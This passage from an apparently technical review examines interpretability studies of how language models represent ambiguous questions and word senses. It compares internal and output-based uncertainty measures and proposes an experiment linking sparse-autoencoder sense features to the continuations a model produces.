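The researchers used two datasets that pair an ambiguous question with a clearer version. For example, adding "in Russia" makes "Who was the president in 1989?" clear. They ran each question through a model, averaged the vectors of all its tokens at layer 14, and trained a linear classifier on the averages to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. It classified 91% to 97% of new questions correctly, depending on the model and dataset. Most of this information was in one coordinate in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and in three in Llama 3.1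 8B. The same coordinates were the most informative for both datasets.

In Mistral, the coordinate is number 2070. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported that Mistral-7B's massive activations occur there. These values are often thousands of times larger than a typical one, and they appear on very few tokens, mainly the first token and punctuation marks. In the two Llama 2 models where the study measured this, their size hardly depended on the text, and replacing them with their average left the model's performance almost unchanged.

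Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found that when a text starts with the special token that marks its beginning, Mistral-7B's massive activation moves to that token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models by putting each vocabulary item in the first position. More than 98% of the items produced a massive activation there, but they rarely did so later in a text. In those models, massive activations therefore depend on a token's position rather than its meaning.

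This suggests that the ambiguity neuron may simply measure the length of the question. Suppose that coordinate 2070 is 300 on the first token and close to zero on all the others. Its average is then 30 for a question of ten tokens and 25 for one of twelve. Clear questions in these datasets tend to be longer, because someone has added a time, a place or another detail, so their averages would be lower.

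This explanation is consistent with the layers involved, since massive activations appear in Mistral-7B at layer 2 and the classifiers of Zhang and colleagues reach almost their full accuracy before layer 5. But it remains a conjecture and might not hold for the other two models. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions of the same length would test it directly. Zhang and colleagues did test their classifiers on 1,000 mostly clear questions from TriviaQA, and the classifiers labeled 89% to 98% of them as clear. But trivia questions are often long, so a classifier that measured length could get similar results.

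Changing these coordinates affected the models' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues took ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly and shifted its state towards the average for questions on which it had asked for clarification or declined to answer. When they shifted only the selected coordinates, Mistral stopped giving direct answers to 18% of the AmbigQA questions, Gemma to 13% and Llama to 52%. Shifting the whole vector raised these figures to 69%, 54% and 63%.

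A random disturbance might also have changed some answers, since the test included only questions that the model had answered directly. But the direction of the shift mattered. When Mistral had declined to answer, the same shift reversed its decision on about 5% of AmbigQA questions, while the opposite shift did so on 20%. The coordinates therefore have some influence on whether the model answers, though their values in normal use could still depend only on length.

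The study also covers questions that are ambiguous for reasons other than word sense. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" is unclear because it doesn't name a country. Averaging over all tokens also hides where in the question a problem arises. Zhang and colleagues list an analysis of single tokens as future work.

### Measuring uncertainty from the output

All these methods have simpler alternatives that use only the model's output. The simplest is token probability. If the model gives its most likely token a low probability, it is uncertain what comes next. Another is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The measure of confidence, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word *True*.

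Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, rather than in wording. To calculate it, one samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model reads "He waited by the bank" and has to say where he was. Four of ten answers are "by the river", three are "on the riverside" and three are "outside a bank branch". Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so the groups have seven and three answers, and the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits.

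Braun and colleagues compared many such measures. The table gives the AUROC for predicting wrong answers, averaged over their three models. The right-hand column covers only comparisons between outputs of similar length, because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning.

| Measure | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the output | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Highest token probability | 0.533 | 0.525 |
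| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Alignment with the four directions | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| Alignment times average entropy | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Among responses of similar length, the internal measure is only slightly better than semantic entropy or average next-token entropy. Combining internal and output measures works best, which suggests they contain partly different information. Token probability did far better in Harshavardhan's study (0.808), but that study used short factual answers. After thousands of tokens of reasoning, a model may assign high probability to its final words even when the reasoning contains a mistake.

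None of these figures measures how well a method detects sense uncertainty. Output measures can come closer if the question is about the word itself. A model that is unsure of the sense of *bank* in "He waited by the bank" should also be unsure when asked whether the word means a riverside or a financial institution. However, the wording of the question and the order of the options may also affect the answer.

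A more open-ended approach is to ask the model for all the possible readings. Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 with AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 examples of ambiguous sentences. People accepted only 32% of GPT-4's readings, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Even a perfect list would show only that a model can find the readings when asked, since it may have settled on one of them when it first read the sentence.

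### A test of the mixture itself

A direct test would compare the mixture of sense features active on a word with the sense the model then uses. It should start with words that have clearly separate senses, such as *bank*.

Researchers would first write sentence openings that end at the ambiguous word, ranging from ones that clearly favour one sense to ones that favour neither. People would rate how well each sense fits after seeing only the words that a left-to-right model has seen. Researchers should keep each person's ratings separate, as Erk and colleagues did.

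The next step is to choose the features for each sense and fix them before looking at the ambiguous openings. Otherwise, researchers could pick the features that happened to produce the expected mixture. He et al. showed how to select a small group of features for each sense from labelled examples. Here the labelled examples would all be clear sentences, and researchers would use a second set of clear sentences to measure how sensitive and selective the features are.

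Testing this requires a measure of the model's interpretation that doesn't involve the features. One could sample 100 continuations of each opening and have people who don't know the activations judge which sense each continuation reflects. If 70 reflect the river sense, the model gives that sense a weight of about 0.7. Activations aren't probabilities, so one would have to use part of the data to work out which mixture of activations corresponds to which weight, and the rest to test whether the relationship holds for new sentences.

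The most informative openings would be those where the model's continuations differ from the human ratings. Suppose raters find an opening evenly balanced, but 95 of the model's 100 continuations are about finance. A mixture that represents the model's uncertainty should lean heavily towards finance. An evenly balanced mixture may reflect the words in the sentence rather than the reading the model is likely to continue with.

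Researchers would reduce one sense feature in small steps and check whether continuations with that sense become steadily rarer while predictions after unrelated words change little. As a control, they would reduce other features that are equally active on the word. They would also repeat the test with an SAE of a different width.

Hanna and Mueller's study of grammar has several of these parts, including two well-defined readings and an intervention that reverses the model's preference between them. But they chose the features by their effect on that same preference, changed them by large amounts, and did not compare the size of the mixture with the strength of the preference across sentences. The study by He and colleagues used word senses and human labels, but each of its contexts has a single correct sense, and its features apply to the state before the word appears. Its method of choosing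 features would fit into Hanna and Mueller's design with little change, since small open models and SAEs for them are available. The human ratings would probably take the most work.
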